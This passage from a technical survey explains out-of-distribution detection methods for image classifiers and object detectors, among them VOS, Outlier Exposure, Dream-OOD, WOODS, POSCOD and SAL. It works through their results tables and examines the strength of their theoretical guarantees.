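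The selector receives even less information than the 9% difference implies, because the energy depends only on the class scores, each a weighted sum of the features. A virtual outlier is 9% farther from the mean in a random direction, so its class scores are spread about 9% more widely around the class average than those of an ordinary draw, but are otherwise much the same. If the features of known objects were Gaussian, the selector could hardly distinguish them from virtual outliers.

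VOS does improve detection, most likely because real features are not Gaussian and training teaches the network to separate real feature lists from artificial ones. Du's thesis provides some support for this, describing the features of a newer type of detector as "highly irregular" and a poor fit to Gaussians. But the main VOS experiments used a different detector, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

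### What VOS achieved

Du and colleagues trained one detector on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 everyday classes, and another on the road scenes of BDD-100k. The outliers were objects from two other collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages. The table shows the FPR95 in percent (lower is better) and the mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure of how well a detector finds and labels known objects (higher is better). All rows use the same network architecture.

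| Method | VOC: COCO | VOC: OpenImages | VOC: mAP | BDD: COCO | BDD: OpenImages | BDD: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 71.0 | 73.1 | 48.7 | 80.9 | 79.0 | 31.2 |
| Energy, ordinary training | 56.9 | 58.7 | 48.7 | 60.1 | 55.0 | 31.2 |
| CSI | 59.9 | 57.4 | 48.1 | 47.1 | 37.1 | 30.6 |
| Generated images as outliers | 60.9 | 60.0 | 48.5 | 57.0 | 50.6 | 31.4 |
| VOS | 47.5 | 51.3 | 48.9 | 44.3 | 35.5 | 31.3 |

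The second row is the most useful comparison because it shows how well the energy performs without the added term. Retraining with virtual outliers lowers the false acceptance rate by 7 to 19 percentage points without reducing the detector's accuracy. Justifying an objective that requires retraining takes this kind of evidence.

VOS's lead over the best alternative is smaller. On Pascal VOC, it leads by 9.4 points for COCO objects, the figure the researchers highlight. On the road scenes, it leads CSI, a method that trains on an additional self-supervised task, by 2.8 points for COCO and 1.5 for OpenImages. These two leads could be luck, because VOS's results varied between three training runs with standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.7 points. A car with this selector would still accept 44% of the unfamiliar COCO objects.

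On CIFAR-10, VOS reduced the average FPR95 across six outlier datasets from 33.0% with the plain energy score to 24.9%. The classifier's accuracy fell from 94.84% to 94.68%.

The researchers also tried other kinds of outliers in place of the virtual ones, with the same loss. In the next table, AUROC is the chance that the selector ranks a random known object above a random COCO outlier, so random guessing scores 50%. The known data is Pascal VOC. Where the researchers tried several variants, the table gives the range.

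| Outliers in training | AUROC (%) | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy, ordinary training) | 83.7 | 48.7 |
| Blends of two known objects | 61.2–64.0 | 44.3–46.9 |
| Boxes that the detector regards as background | 63.5–77.3 | 48.1–48.5 |
| Features of known objects plus noise | 66.7–68.0 | 48.6–48.7 |
| Images from a generative network | 83.7 | 48.5 |
| Pure Gaussian noise as features | 86.0 | 48.5 |
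| Virtual outliers (VOS) | 88.7 | 48.9 |

The choice of artificial outliers matters more than the decision to use them. Three of the six kinds made detection much worse than using none, and a fourth made no difference. Du and colleagues say that the background boxes fail because they are too similar to known objects, and this explanation is also plausible for the noisy features and the blends. A selector that learns to reject inputs like these must also treat much of the known data as unreliable.

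Surprisingly, pure noise provides 2.3 of the 5.0 points that VOS gains over ordinary training, although it is generated without regard to the edges of the known classes. So nearly half of the gain could come from learning to tell real features from artificial ones. The rest seems to depend on where the outliers are placed.

The form of the loss matters too. Du and colleagues tried the virtual outliers with an older loss, which penalises energies on the wrong side of two hand-picked margins. On the road scenes, this raised the FPR95 for COCO from 44.3% to 54.3% and lowered the mAP from 31.3 to 29.5. On Pascal VOC, adding an "outlier" class to the classifier gave an FPR95 of 65.3%, worse than the 56.9% of the detector with no outliers. Theorists often describe the problem using such a class, so a formulation that is convenient for proofs may not work well for training.

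### Borrowing real images

The designer can also use real images of other things as the reference. This is Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich published in 2019, three years before VOS. The classifier trains on labelled known data as usual, and on a second collection of images for which the target is an even split between the known classes. The objective is

cross-entropy on known data + α · cross-entropy between an even split and the prediction on borrowed images

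With K known classes, the prediction that minimises this for an input x gives each class y the probability

( P(y | x) + α·g/K ) / ( 1 + α·g )

where g is the density ratio with the borrowed collection as the reference. This follows from minimising the two cross-entropies together at each input, since the best prediction is then the average of the two targets, weighted by how often each applies. When g is zero, the formula gives the ordinary class probabilities, and as g grows it approaches 1/K.

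Outlier Exposure thus makes the confidence depend on the density ratio, which it does not after ordinary training. In the road pictures from the discussion of the ideal selector, with ten classes and α = 0.5, the clear car has a class probability of 0.95 and a ratio of 0.1, so its confidence is 0.91. The helicopter has the same class probability but a ratio of 2, so its confidence drops to 0.53. The blurred shape gets 0.58. The formula adds the same amount to every class, so the most probable label stays the same. The drawback is that a confidence of about 0.55 can now mean that the input is either strange or merely blurred.

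Du and colleagues compared this method with VOS on Pascal VOC, using OpenImages as the source of borrowed outliers and COCO for the test. Outlier Exposure had an AUROC of 90.2%, against 88.7% for VOS. Real photographs were therefore a slightly better reference than artificial features, at least when the test outliers were photographs of everyday objects too. (How well the method copes with less familiar outliers is part of the evidence on transfer.)

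Borrowed images also need more human work. A picture of a dog among the outliers would teach the selector to reject dogs, so the researchers had to remove every borrowed image that overlapped with the 20 known classes, a step VOS does not need.

### NPOS and Dream-OOD

NPOS, a 2023 method by Tao and colleagues, changes the reference again by dropping the assumption that features are Gaussian. It looks for known inputs whose k-th nearest neighbour in the training data is unusually far away, which suggests that they are at the edge of the known data. It then draws candidates from a small Gaussian around each of these inputs and keeps the candidate farthest from the training data by the same measure. The reference is thus concentrated just outside the sparse edges of the known data, whatever their shape.

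Dream-OOD, which Du presents in the thesis, turns such feature lists into pictures. It uses Stable Diffusion, a network that generates images from text. First, it trains an image encoder whose output for a picture of a hen, say, is close to Stable Diffusion's internal code for the word "hen". Next, it samples codes at the edge of each class, as NPOS does. It then gives Stable Diffusion each new code in place of the class name, so a code from the edge of the hen class produces a picture of something not quite a hen. Finally, it trains a classifier on the known and generated images, adding β times a logistic loss on the energy, as in VOS.

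People can look at these pictures and judge whether they are reasonable outliers, which they cannot do with a list of features. But Dream-OOD is less self-sufficient than it seems, because it relies heavily on the knowledge of the world that Stable Diffusion learned from five billion captioned images.

Du tested all three methods on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the FPR95 in percent for four collections of outliers: plants and animals (iNaturalist), two sets of scenes (Places and SUN) and close-ups of surfaces (Textures). ReAct adjusts the internal activations of a trained network without retraining it.

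| Method | iNaturalist | Places | SUN | Textures | Average | Accuracy on known data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, ordinary training | 32.5 | 50.8 | 47.6 | 63.8 | 48.7 | 87.6 |
| ReAct | 22.4 | 45.1 | 37.9 | 59.3 | 41.2 | 87.6 |
| VOS | 43.0 | 47.6 | 39.4 | 66.1 | 49.0 | 87.5 |
| NPOS | 53.8 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 9.0 | 44.0 | 85.4 |
| Dream-OOD | 24.1 | 39.9 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 38.8 | 87.5 |

Here VOS is no better on average than the energy score of an ordinary network, so its success with object detectors did not carry over. Dream-OOD has the best average, but it leads ReAct by only 2.4 points and needed 100,000 generated images and a new training run. On Places, it leads ReAct by 5.2 points. Du reports a 19.8-point improvement there over NPOS, "the best baseline", but NPOS is one of the weaker methods on Places.

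The pattern across columns is more informative than the averages. NPOS accepts 9% of the textures and Dream-OOD 54%, but on iNaturalist NPOS accepts 54% and Dream-OOD 24%. The order also reverses on CIFAR-100, where NPOS accepts 11% of house numbers and Dream-OOD 59%, but NPOS accepts 52% of iSUN, a collection of scenes, and Dream-OOD 1%. This looks a lot like the parcels, where each reference was good at catching some outliers and bad at catching others. However, the reference may not fully explain these results, because nearest-neighbour distances in an ordinary network, with no artificial outliers, already reduced the rate on Textures to 13%.

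In Dream-OOD, Du compared several ways of choosing what to generate. Naming classes outside the known 100 gave an average FPR95 of 43.6%. Adding random noise to the codes of known classes gave 41.4%, as did averaging the codes of two classes, which often produced pictures that still belonged to a known class. The edge samples gave the lowest rate, 38.8%. Sampling too far from the edge also made detection worse, because the pictures were so different from known data that the network learned little from them about where the boundary should be.

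The weight β also needed tuning. On ImageNet-100, 1.0 worked best and much larger values made detection worse, while Du used 2.5 for CIFAR-100. If the designer uses the generated outliers both to train and to choose β, the choice will favour values that work well against those outliers.

Researchers have continued in this direction, and Du's thesis lists three papers from 2024 that generate outliers as images. Better generators make the pictures more realistic and give designers more references to choose from, but the designer of a road detector still has to decide whether to generate moose, helicopters or patches of unfamiliar texture.

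## Learning from unlabelled deployment data

The designer can deploy the classifier and record its inputs instead of guessing whether moose or helicopters are more likely to appear. Recording costs almost nothing and captures the outliers that occur in practice. But nobody has labelled which inputs are outliers, and most of them are probably ordinary traffic.

Researchers usually describe such wild data with a model named after the statistician P. J. Huber, in which each input is an outlier with probability π and known data otherwise:

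P_wild = (1 − π) · P_in + π · P_out

### Measuring false acceptance without labels

Anyone can count the share of wild inputs that a selector accepts. Under the mixture model, that share is an average of two acceptance rates:

wild acceptance = (1 − π) · known acceptance + π · false acceptance rate

The labelled sample gives the known acceptance. If the designer also knows π, only one quantity is missing, and it is the one that known data could never supply:

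false acceptance rate = (wild acceptance − (1 − π) · known acceptance) / π

Suppose that a fraction π = 0.1 of the wild data are outliers, and that the selector accepts 95% of known data and 86% of wild data. Known data contributes 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.855 to the wild acceptance rate of 0.86. Outliers contribute the remaining 0.005, and dividing this by π gives a false acceptance rate of 5%.

The division by π also magnifies every error. If the true wild acceptance is 0.87 rather than 0.86, the false acceptance rate is 15% rather than 5%. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,000 labelled outliers would be enough to estimate the false acceptance rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Doing the same with wild data requires estimating the wild acceptance to within 0.001, which takes about 1.8 million inputs, even if the known acceptance is exact. If only 1% of inputs are outliers,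 it takes 180 million. A camera that records ten frames a second collects 1.8 million in about two days, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer independent draws.

### The best selector does not depend on the outlier share

Finding a good selector is easier than measuring how good it is. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, fix the share of known data that the selector may reject, say 5%. Every selector they compare then has a known acceptance of 0.95, so the false acceptance rate rises and falls with the wild acceptance. The selector that accepts the least wild data therefore also accepts the fewest outliers, and the designer can look for it without knowing π, as long as π is above zero.

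How common an input is in wild data, relative to known data, is (1 − π) + π·g, where g is the density ratio. This quantity increases with g, so ranking inputs by it gives the same order as ranking them by g. But the differences between inputs shrink as π gets smaller, so it takes much more data to detect the order. In the earlier road example, the clear car had a density ratio of 0.1 and the helicopter had 2. With π = 0.1, the corresponding values in wild data are 0.91 and 1.10, and with π = 0.01 they are 0.991 and 1.010.

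The impossibility argument about the two cities, where every outlier looks exactly like a car in one and exactly like a bus in the other, no longer holds once the selector has wild data. The known data was the same in both cities, half cars and half buses. If 10% of the wild inputs are outliers, 55% of wild inputs look like cars in the first city and 45% in the second, and a thousand wild inputs are enough to tell the cities apart. The selector can then reject whichever vehicle appears more often than it did in the known data. Blanchard and colleagues stress that their method suits this kind of case, where outliers sit in the middle of the known data. A single such outlier can't be detected, but many of them make the wild data denser there than it would be without them.

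They prove a general version for any set of selectors with a finite VC dimension. From the selectors that meet the limit on the known sample, with a small allowance for sampling error, the learner picks the one that accepts the least of the wild sample. As both samples grow, the chosen selector's false acceptance rate approaches the best available in the set, whatever the outliers are like. The bound on the excess over that best rate again contains a factor of 1/π. There would be no guarantee without the unlabelled data, whereas in ordinary two-class learning unlabelled data helps only a little, if at all.

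If π is zero, the learner is trying to separate two samples from the same distribution and can only guess. Blanchard and colleagues handle this case by adding a few artificial outliers, drawn from a uniform distribution, to the wild inputs. If there are real outliers, they far outnumber the artificial ones. Otherwise, the selector rejects inputs where known data is sparse. Very few artificial outliers work best when real ones are present, but the selector needs enough of them to learn from when there are none.

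### Why nobody can read the outlier share off the data

A designer still needs π to measure the false acceptance rate or to set α from costs, but even unlimited known and wild data does not determine π.

Suppose a wild stream is 90% ordinary traffic and 10% helicopters. The same stream could be described as 80% known data and 20% outliers, where half of the outliers are helicopters and the other half look exactly like ordinary traffic. Both descriptions predict the same recordings. In general, the designer can move any share γ of the stream from the known data to the outlier distribution and raise the outlier share π by γ without changing the mixture. At the extreme, π is 1 and the whole stream is classed as outliers.

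The measured false acceptance rate depends heavily on which description is right. With the same acceptance rates as before, 0.95 and 0.86, it would be:

| Assumed outlier share | Implied false acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 12% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 100% | 86% |

Blanchard and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the outlier distribution is "proper", meaning that it is not itself a mixture of the known distribution and something else. Only one value of π, the smallest that explains the wild data, is compatible with a proper outlier distribution.

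Proper outliers may overlap with known data. The assumption only requires the ratio of outlier density to known density to come arbitrarily close to zero somewhere, so that outliers almost never resemble some of the known inputs. For example, if known data is uniform on [0, 2] and outliers are uniform on [1, 3], only known data falls below 1. If inputs below 1 make up half of the known sample and 45% of the wild sample, known data must account for 90% of the wild sample.

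The assumption can fail without anything looking suspicious. Suppose known data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and outliers follow one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2. The ratio of the outlier density to the known density is 0.5 at the centre and higher everywhere else, so the outlier distribution can be written as a mixture in which the known distribution has a weight of one half. Even with unlimited data, a designer would estimate π at half its true value. This particular problem fades as the number of features grows, and with ten independent features of this kind the weight is only about 0.1%. Franc and colleagues consider the assumption practical and typically satisfied, which seems plausible for pictures, but wild data cannot confirm it.

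With finite samples there is a further asymmetry. A false acceptance rate cannot be negative, so every selector gives a lower limit on π:

π ≥ 1 − wild acceptance / known acceptance

For the running example the limit is 1 − 0.86/0.95, or 9.5%. If each rate could be off by 0.01, it drops to 1 − 0.87/0.94, or 7.4%. A limit above zero proves that the wild sample contains something other than known data. But Blanchard and colleagues show that no useful upper limit holds for every pair of distributions, even if the outliers are proper, because outliers can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from known data. They construct an estimator that converges to the right π as the sample grows, but no estimator can guarantee any particular accuracy at a given sample size.

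When the selector accepts a smaller share of wild data than of known data, the implied false acceptance rate rises with π, as the table shows. A lower limit on π therefore gives a lower limit on the false acceptance rate. Without further assumptions, there is no upper limit on π and so none on that rate, which means the designer can prove that a selector is unsafe but not that it is safe.

Finding a selector does not have the same problem. For a fixed share of rejected known data, the best selector is the same however the mixture is described, because no selector can reject a hidden outlier without also rejecting the known data it resembles.

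### WOODS: limits in place of a weight

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to neural networks and added the classifier. Its method, WOODS, minimises the share of wild inputs that the selector accepts, while ensuring that the selector rejects at most 5% of known data and that the classifier's loss on known data does not exceed a set limit. In the experiments, this limit was twice the network's loss before this training.

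Both parts of Du's combined objective are present, but the designer sets limits instead of choosing α. Most of the wild inputs that the objective tries to reject are ordinary known data, and the 5% limit stops the selector from rejecting them all. With so few rejections allowed, the selector has to use them where wild data is most over-represented.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues replace the selector's error counts with a sigmoid loss, which moves smoothly from 0 to 1 as the selector's score crosses the threshold. For any input, the sigmoid losses for accepting and rejecting it add up to exactly 1. If the average rejection loss on known data is 0.05, the average acceptance loss on known data must be 0.95, so the mixture identity still holds with losses in place of error rates. The logarithmic loss lacks this property, so limiting one kind of error does not fix what known data contributes to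 the wild average.

The selector's score is the energy, as in VOS, multiplied by a learned slope. (As printed, the training formula has the right signs only if that slope is negative.)

To enforce the limits, WOODS uses the augmented Lagrangian method. Let u be the amount by which a loss exceeds its limit. At each training step, the weight on that loss is

max(0, λ + β·u)

where λ and β are numbers that the algorithm adjusts. With λ = 1, β = 2 and a limit of 0.05, a rejection loss of 0.15 on known data gets a weight of 1.2, while a loss of zero gets 0.9. After each pass through the data, the algorithm changes λ according to whether the network violates the limit. It also multiplies β by 1.1 or 1.5 if the loss exceeds the limit by more than a tolerance. So there is still a weighted sum at every step, but its weights move until the network meets the limits, much as in the method that Ramirez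 and colleagues recommend.

The experiments used a tolerance of 0.05, equal to the limit on rejecting known data, so a loss of 0.10 would count as good enough. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also chose their training settings with a validation set that included clean outliers. A designer who has only known and wild data could not do this, but could use the mixture identity as a substitute if π is known.

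Their guarantee extends Blanchard and colleagues' result to the sigmoid loss, for two known classes. The selector's excess loss on outliers is at most a constant times 1/π times a sum of sampling errors. Those errors include the network's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well it can fit random labels. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is uninformative for large networks, which can fit random labels perfectly. They conjecture, but don't prove, that three features of their training limit what the network can fit: a penalty on large weights, the need to keep classifying well, and small steps from an already trained network.

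### POSCOD: estimating the density ratio and the outlier share

In their 2024 paper, Franc and colleagues instead estimate the density ratio and put it into the formula they had already derived for the best selector. The formula adds a multiple of the ratio to the expected misclassification loss. They call this method POSCOD.

It pools the known and wild samples, marks each input with the sample it came from, and trains a second classifier to predict the mark. If the samples are equally large, the odds that an input x came from the wild sample are

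odds(x) = (1 − π) + π·g(x)

Subtracting 1 − π from the odds and dividing the result by π gives the density ratio. With π = 0.1, odds of 0.91 give a ratio of 0.1 and odds of 1.1 give a ratio of 2. An error of 0.01 in the odds changes the ratio by 0.1, the same tenfold magnification as before.

The usual formula for a two-way classifier, the sigmoid, doesn't suit these odds. It lets them fall all the way to zero, as if the classifier could be certain that an input came from the known sample. But nine tenths of the wild sample is known data too, so the true odds never fall below 0.9. Franc and colleagues therefore add a constant a ≥ 0 to the formula:

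probability of the known sample = 1 / (1 + a + exp(θ·φ(x)))

Here φ(x) is the list of the original classifier's features with a 1 added at the end, and θ is a list of learned weights. The odds are now a + exp(θ·φ(x)) and cannot fall below a. Training estimates a along with θ, and if the samples are the same size, the estimate of π is 1 − a. The corrected formula is exact if the features of known data and of outliers both follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. It may also work well when they do not, but someone has to check this for each data set.

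In effect, POSCOD estimates π from the inputs that look least like outliers. It therefore needs proper outliers, because if the density ratio never approaches zero, the minimum of the odds is higher than 1 − π and the estimate of π is too low.

The correction should affect the scale of the density ratio more than its order, because the odds are already in the right order. The ImageNet experiments are consistent with this. In the next table, half of the inputs in the wild samples were outliers. The measure is the same as in the earlier ImageNet comparison, so lower is better.

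| Selector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both scores, corrected sigmoid | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |
| Sum of both scores, ordinary sigmoid | 7.28 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 5.33 | 7.22 |
| Density ratio alone, corrected sigmoid | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
| Density ratio alone, ordinary sigmoid | 13.88 | 15.21 | 11.32 | 11.54 | 13.57 |

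The correction improves the sum by about one point on average, because adding two scores only makes sense if both have the right scale. It slightly worsens the results for the density ratio alone, where only the order counts. The corrected sum averages 5.8, compared with 6.1 for the same formula with clean outliers, so mixing in known data did no visible harm here. This test favours the method because half the stream is outliers, but Franc and colleagues report that their conclusions hold for a wide range of outlier shares.

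POSCOD keeps the original network fixed and trains only a small model on its features. It is therefore evidence for using wild data, but not for Du's idea of adding a term to the training of the whole network. Narasimhan and colleagues also use a wild sample in their decoupled loss, with an ordinary sigmoid.

### SAL: filter first, then train

WOODS and POSCOD treat the whole wild sample as if it were the outlier class and rely on the mathematics to cancel the known data in it. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, first try to remove the known data. Their method is called SAL, for "separate and learn", and works as follows:

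1. Train a classifier on labelled known data by ordinary empirical risk minimisation. Then compute the gradient of the loss for every training example and take the average. A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each of the network's weights changes.
2. Run the classifier on the wild inputs. For each one, pretend that the predicted label is correct, compute the gradient of the loss, and subtract the average from step 1.
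3. Collect these differences in a matrix and find its top singular vector v. This is the direction of length 1 along which the squared projections of the differences have the largest sum.
4. Score each wild input by the squared projection of its difference on v.
5. Flag every wild input whose score exceeds a threshold T, set so that about 95% of labelled known data would fall below it.
6. Train a selector to separate the known data from the flagged inputs, while continuing to train the classifier.

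In practice, the researchers compute gradients only for the weights of the second-to-last layer. They also describe a version with a separate average and v for each predicted class. Using more than one direction made detection slightly worse.

Step 6 is Du's combined objective, with the flagged inputs in place of labelled outliers. In the experiments, the selector's loss had a weight of 10. Like Du's other weights, this is a chosen setting and doesn't measure how bad an error would be.

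The filter is based on the idea that training has already made the loss on known data small, so known data produces small gradients. Outliers should produce larger gradients that share a direction. But the size of the gradient depends on the classifier's confidence. For cross-entropy, the gradient is proportional to the difference between the predicted probabilities and a list with a 1 for the predicted label and 0 elsewhere. With three classes and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the squared length of that difference is 0.26. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, it is 0.00015, about 1,700 times smaller.

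An outlier that the network classifies with near certainty therefore scores close to ordinary known data, and the filter misses it. This is a serious limitation, because the detector was highly confident in its label for the helicopter, the outlier that motivated the approach. The filter may also flag known data, such as a blurred picture that could be a car or a van, because it produces a large gradient.

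### How many inputs the filter gets wrong

Du and colleagues measured both kinds of error, using Textures as the outliers in a wild sample with π = 0.1. With CIFAR-10 as known data, the filter missed 17% of the outliers and flagged 1.8% of the known inputs. With CIFAR-100, which is harder to classify, it missed 30% and flagged 3.7%.

Known inputs are nine times as common as outliers in this sample, so even a small error rate puts many of them in the flagged set. On CIFAR-100, flagged known inputs make up 0.9 · 0.037 = 0.033 of the wild sample, and flagged outliers make up 0.1 · 0.70 = 0.07. About a third of the "outliers" that the selector trains on are thus known data, compared with about a sixth on CIFAR-10. The flagged set is still far from clean, but it is much better than the unfiltered sample, which is nine tenths known data.

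The researchers repeated the CIFAR-100 measurement for other outlier shares. The last column follows from the other three:

| Outliers in the wild sample | Outliers missed | Known inputs flagged | Known data among the flagged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 48% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.7% | 32% |
| 20% | 22% | 4.5% | 19% |
| 50% | 20% | 4.7% | 6% |

If the error rates stayed at their 5% values when only 1% of inputs were outliers, 83% of the flagged inputs would be known data.

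Yet the finished selector's false acceptance rate on Textures stayed between 5.6% and 5.8% in all four rows. Blanchard and colleagues' argument helps to explain why. If the known data among the training outliers is a random sample of known data, it shrinks the differences between inputs but doesn't change their order. The known data that SAL flags isn't random, because the filter favours inputs that are ambiguous to the classifier, so the selector may learn to reject those. That would help a designer who wants to pass ambiguous pictures to a human.

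Missed outliers could do more harm if they differ from the ones the filter catches. The selector would then never train on the confident mistakes, and would later reject inputs like these mistakes only if they happen to resemble the outliers it trained on.

### What the theorems say

Theorem 1 limits the filter's two errors. For known data, the share of inputs that the filter flags is at most

8β₁R* / T + sampling terms

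R* is the lowest expected loss that any network of the chosen architecture can reach on known data. β₁ is a smoothness constant that limits how fast the gradient can change with the weights. For a smooth loss that is never negative, a small loss implies a small gradient, so the average score of known inputs is at most 8β₁R*, apart from sampling error. Markov's inequality then limits the fraction of known inputs that can have high scores. For example, if non-negative numbers average 0.08, at most 8% of them can exceed 1. The sampling error terms shrink like √(d/n) and √(d/((1 − π)m)), where d is the number of weights, n the number of labelled examples and m the number of wild inputs.

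For outliers, the argument runs the other way. The theorem assumes that the average gradients of known and wild data are at least a distance ζ apart, for every network that is accurate enough on known data. The average score over the whole wild sample must then be close to ζ² or higher. Known inputs contribute little to it, so the outliers must account for nearly all of it, although they are only a share π of the sample. Their average score is therefore at least Δ/π, again apart from sampling error, where

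Δ = 0.98η²ζ² − 8β₁R*

and η is a number between 0 and 1 that leaves some room for error. If no score can exceed M′, a high average means that only a limited share of outliers can score below T:

share missed ≤ (1 − average outlier score / M′) / (1 − T/M′)

The corresponding term in the theorem, δ(T), has max(0, 1 − Δ/π) in the numerator, without the division by M′. This looks like a slip. Suppose that R* is zero, every known input scores 0, every outlier scores 20, π is 0.1, M′ is 40 and T is 30. The average gradients are then 0.1 · √20 ≈ 0.45 apart, so Δ can be as high as about 0.196. That exceeds π, so the printed formula gives a main error of zero, even though the filter misses every outlier.

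Theorem 2 inherits the problem. It gives conditions under which the main error is small or zero, and the second of them is

ζ ≥ 2.011√(8β₁R*) + 1.011√π

With M′ restored, this condition is not enough. The main error would vanish only if every outlier had the highest possible score.

Theorem 3 turns the filter's errors into a guarantee for the selector. With probability at least 0.89, the selector's risk (its expected loss on known data plus its expected loss on outliers) is at most the sum of

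- the lowest risk of any selector in the chosen set
- 3.5L·δ(T)/(1 − δ(T)), the damage from outliers that the filter missed
- 9(1 − π)Lβ₁R* / (π(1 − δ(T))T), the damage from known data among the flagged inputs
- two sampling terms, which shrink as n and m grow

L is the largest possible value of the selector's loss. The first term is what the designer wants, and the guarantee is useful only if the other terms are small.

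### Testing the guarantee

At π = 0.1, 9(1 − π)/π is 81, so the damage from flagged known data is at least 81Lβ₁R*/T. If L, β₁ and T are all 1 and R* is 0.01, which would be excellent for a classifier, this term is 0.81. A selector that accepts everything has a risk of about 1 on this scale, so a guarantee of coming within 0.81 of the best selector is nearly worthless. Reducing the term to 0.05 would require an R* of about 0.0006. At π = 0.01, with R* still 0.01, the factor is 891 and the term is 8.9. A higher T lowers the term but lets more outliers through the filter.

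Du and colleagues argue that R* can be close to zero in very large networks, and they leave it out when they check the condition in Theorem 2. Results from their own CIFAR-100 classifier do not support this. It gets about 26% of test images wrong, and on each of those it gives the right label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. Its expected loss is therefore at least 0.18. R* is the expected loss of the best possible network and might be lower, but nobody has produced that network. With R* = 0.18, the omitted term is about 15.

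The omission also affects the check. For a wild sample that was half Textures, the researchers measured a ζ of 2.49, above the 0.71 that the condition requires when R* is zero. If R* is 0.18 and β₁ is 1, the condition requires 3.13. β₁ is unknown for a real network, so the check does not establish whether the condition holds. The assumption also covers every sufficiently accurate network, so measuring a particular one cannot confirm it.

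The condition becomes harder to meet as outliers become rarer, although the formula seems to imply the opposite. Wild data mixes known data and outliers, so its average gradient differs from that of known data by π times D, the distance between the average gradients of known data and outliers. Even with an R* of zero, the condition therefore requires D to be at least 1.011/√π, which is 3.2 when 10% of inputs are outliers and 10.1 when 1% are. D can be small even for outliers that look nothing like known data, if the classifier is confident about them or if the gradients of different kinds of outliers cancel out. The filter uses squared projections, so it may still work in the second case, but the theorem would not apply.

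The sampling terms are no better. The one for missed outliers is proportional to √(d/(π²n)). For a network with a million weights, 25,000 labelled examples and π = 0.1, this expression is about 63 before multiplying by an unspecified constant, even though the share of missed outliers can't exceed 1. In Theorem 3, the sampling term for wild data grows roughly like 1/π² when outliers are rare, so keeping it the same when outliers fall from 10% to 1% would require about 10,000 times as many wild inputs.

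SAL's measured filtering errors are nevertheless far below anything the theorems could guarantee, and on CIFAR-100 the finished selector accepted 1.9% of outliers on average when they came from the same collections as those in the wild sample. The theorems do show that the method depends on a good classifier, outliers that pull on its weights, and a wild sample with enough such outliers. But as numerical guarantees for a neural network, they are about as uninformative as the classical bound on its accuracy, and no test sample can make up for that without labelled outliers.

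### What the wild sample has to look like

All these methods assume that the known part of the wild data has the same distribution as the labelled training data. The CIFAR experiments with WOODS and SAL guarantee this by splitting one dataset into two halves, training on one and mixing outliers into the other.

On a real road it is only approximately true. Suppose the designer collected the labelled pictures in summer and the wild ones in winter, there are no outliers, and snow lowers the selector's acceptance of ordinary traffic from 95% to 86%. The lower limit on π would then be 9.5%. WOODS would learn to reject snowy streets, since they are over-represented in the wild data, and SAL might flag them. This is mathematically correct, because snowy streets are not from the training distribution, but a designer who wants the car to keep driving in winter would not want them rejected. Unlabelled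 data cannot show whether a new kind of input is an outlier or an ordinary change in the weather.

The methods also assume that future outliers will resemble the recorded ones. The outliers in the wild sample play the same role as Steinwart and colleagues' reference distribution. They are a much better choice than uniform noise because they really occurred, but which outliers the sample contains depends on the roads where the cars happened to drive. WOODS accepted 0.5% of house-number pictures when its wild sample contained other house-number pictures, and 72% when the sample contained a general collection of photographs instead.

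Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect the design of the selector to matter in the second situation. WOODS uses the energy, which detects some outliers even before any training on wild data. They also tried a separate small network as the selector. It did better on familiar outliers, but they expected it to transfer less well because it starts with no information about outliers.

Rare outliers are a problem even if nothing changes over time. If helicopters make up one input in a million, they can change the wild acceptance by at most 0.000001, so the selector can accept all of them while barely worsening its training objective. The selector therefore learns from wild data mostly about the outliers that a car meets often, which someone could also have photographed and labelled.

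The designer doesn't need the assumption about the future just to sort inputs that are already in the wild sample. Blanchard and colleagues note that their results extend to this task. A company could use such a method to search last month's recordings for outliers, and the guarantee would apply to those recordings. The car, however, has to decide about the next frame, so its designer still needs the assumption.

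## What joint training costs and how well it transfers

In the main experiments with SAL, the test outliers resemble the training outliers by design. Du and colleagues used the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as known data and a Wide ResNet-40-2, a fairly small image classifier. The wild data was 10% outliers (π = 0.1), which came from five collections: house numbers, scenes, textures and two versions of the scene collection LSUN. For each collection, they built a separate wild sample, trained a model on it, and tested that model on other pictures from the same collection. The 1.88% in the table is therefore an average over five models, each tested on the kind of outlier it was trained on.

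| Method | Second term in training | Average FPR95 (%) | Accuracy on known data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | no | 79.94 | 75.96 |
| KNN+ | no | 46.40 | 73.78 |
| ASH | no | 42.81 | 75.96 |
| SAL's filter score alone | no | 33.58 | 75.96 |
| Outlier Exposure | yes | 18.89 | 71.65 |
| WOODS | yes | 7.80 | 75.22 |
| SAL | yes | 1.88 | 73.71 |

ASH prunes and rescales the activations of a trained network. KNN+ uses a network trained to place similar images close together, and measures the distance to the nearest training examples. The fourth row applies SAL's gradient score directly to the test images, without training a selector. The drop from 33.58% to 1.88% is good evidence that retraining improves on using a score alone.

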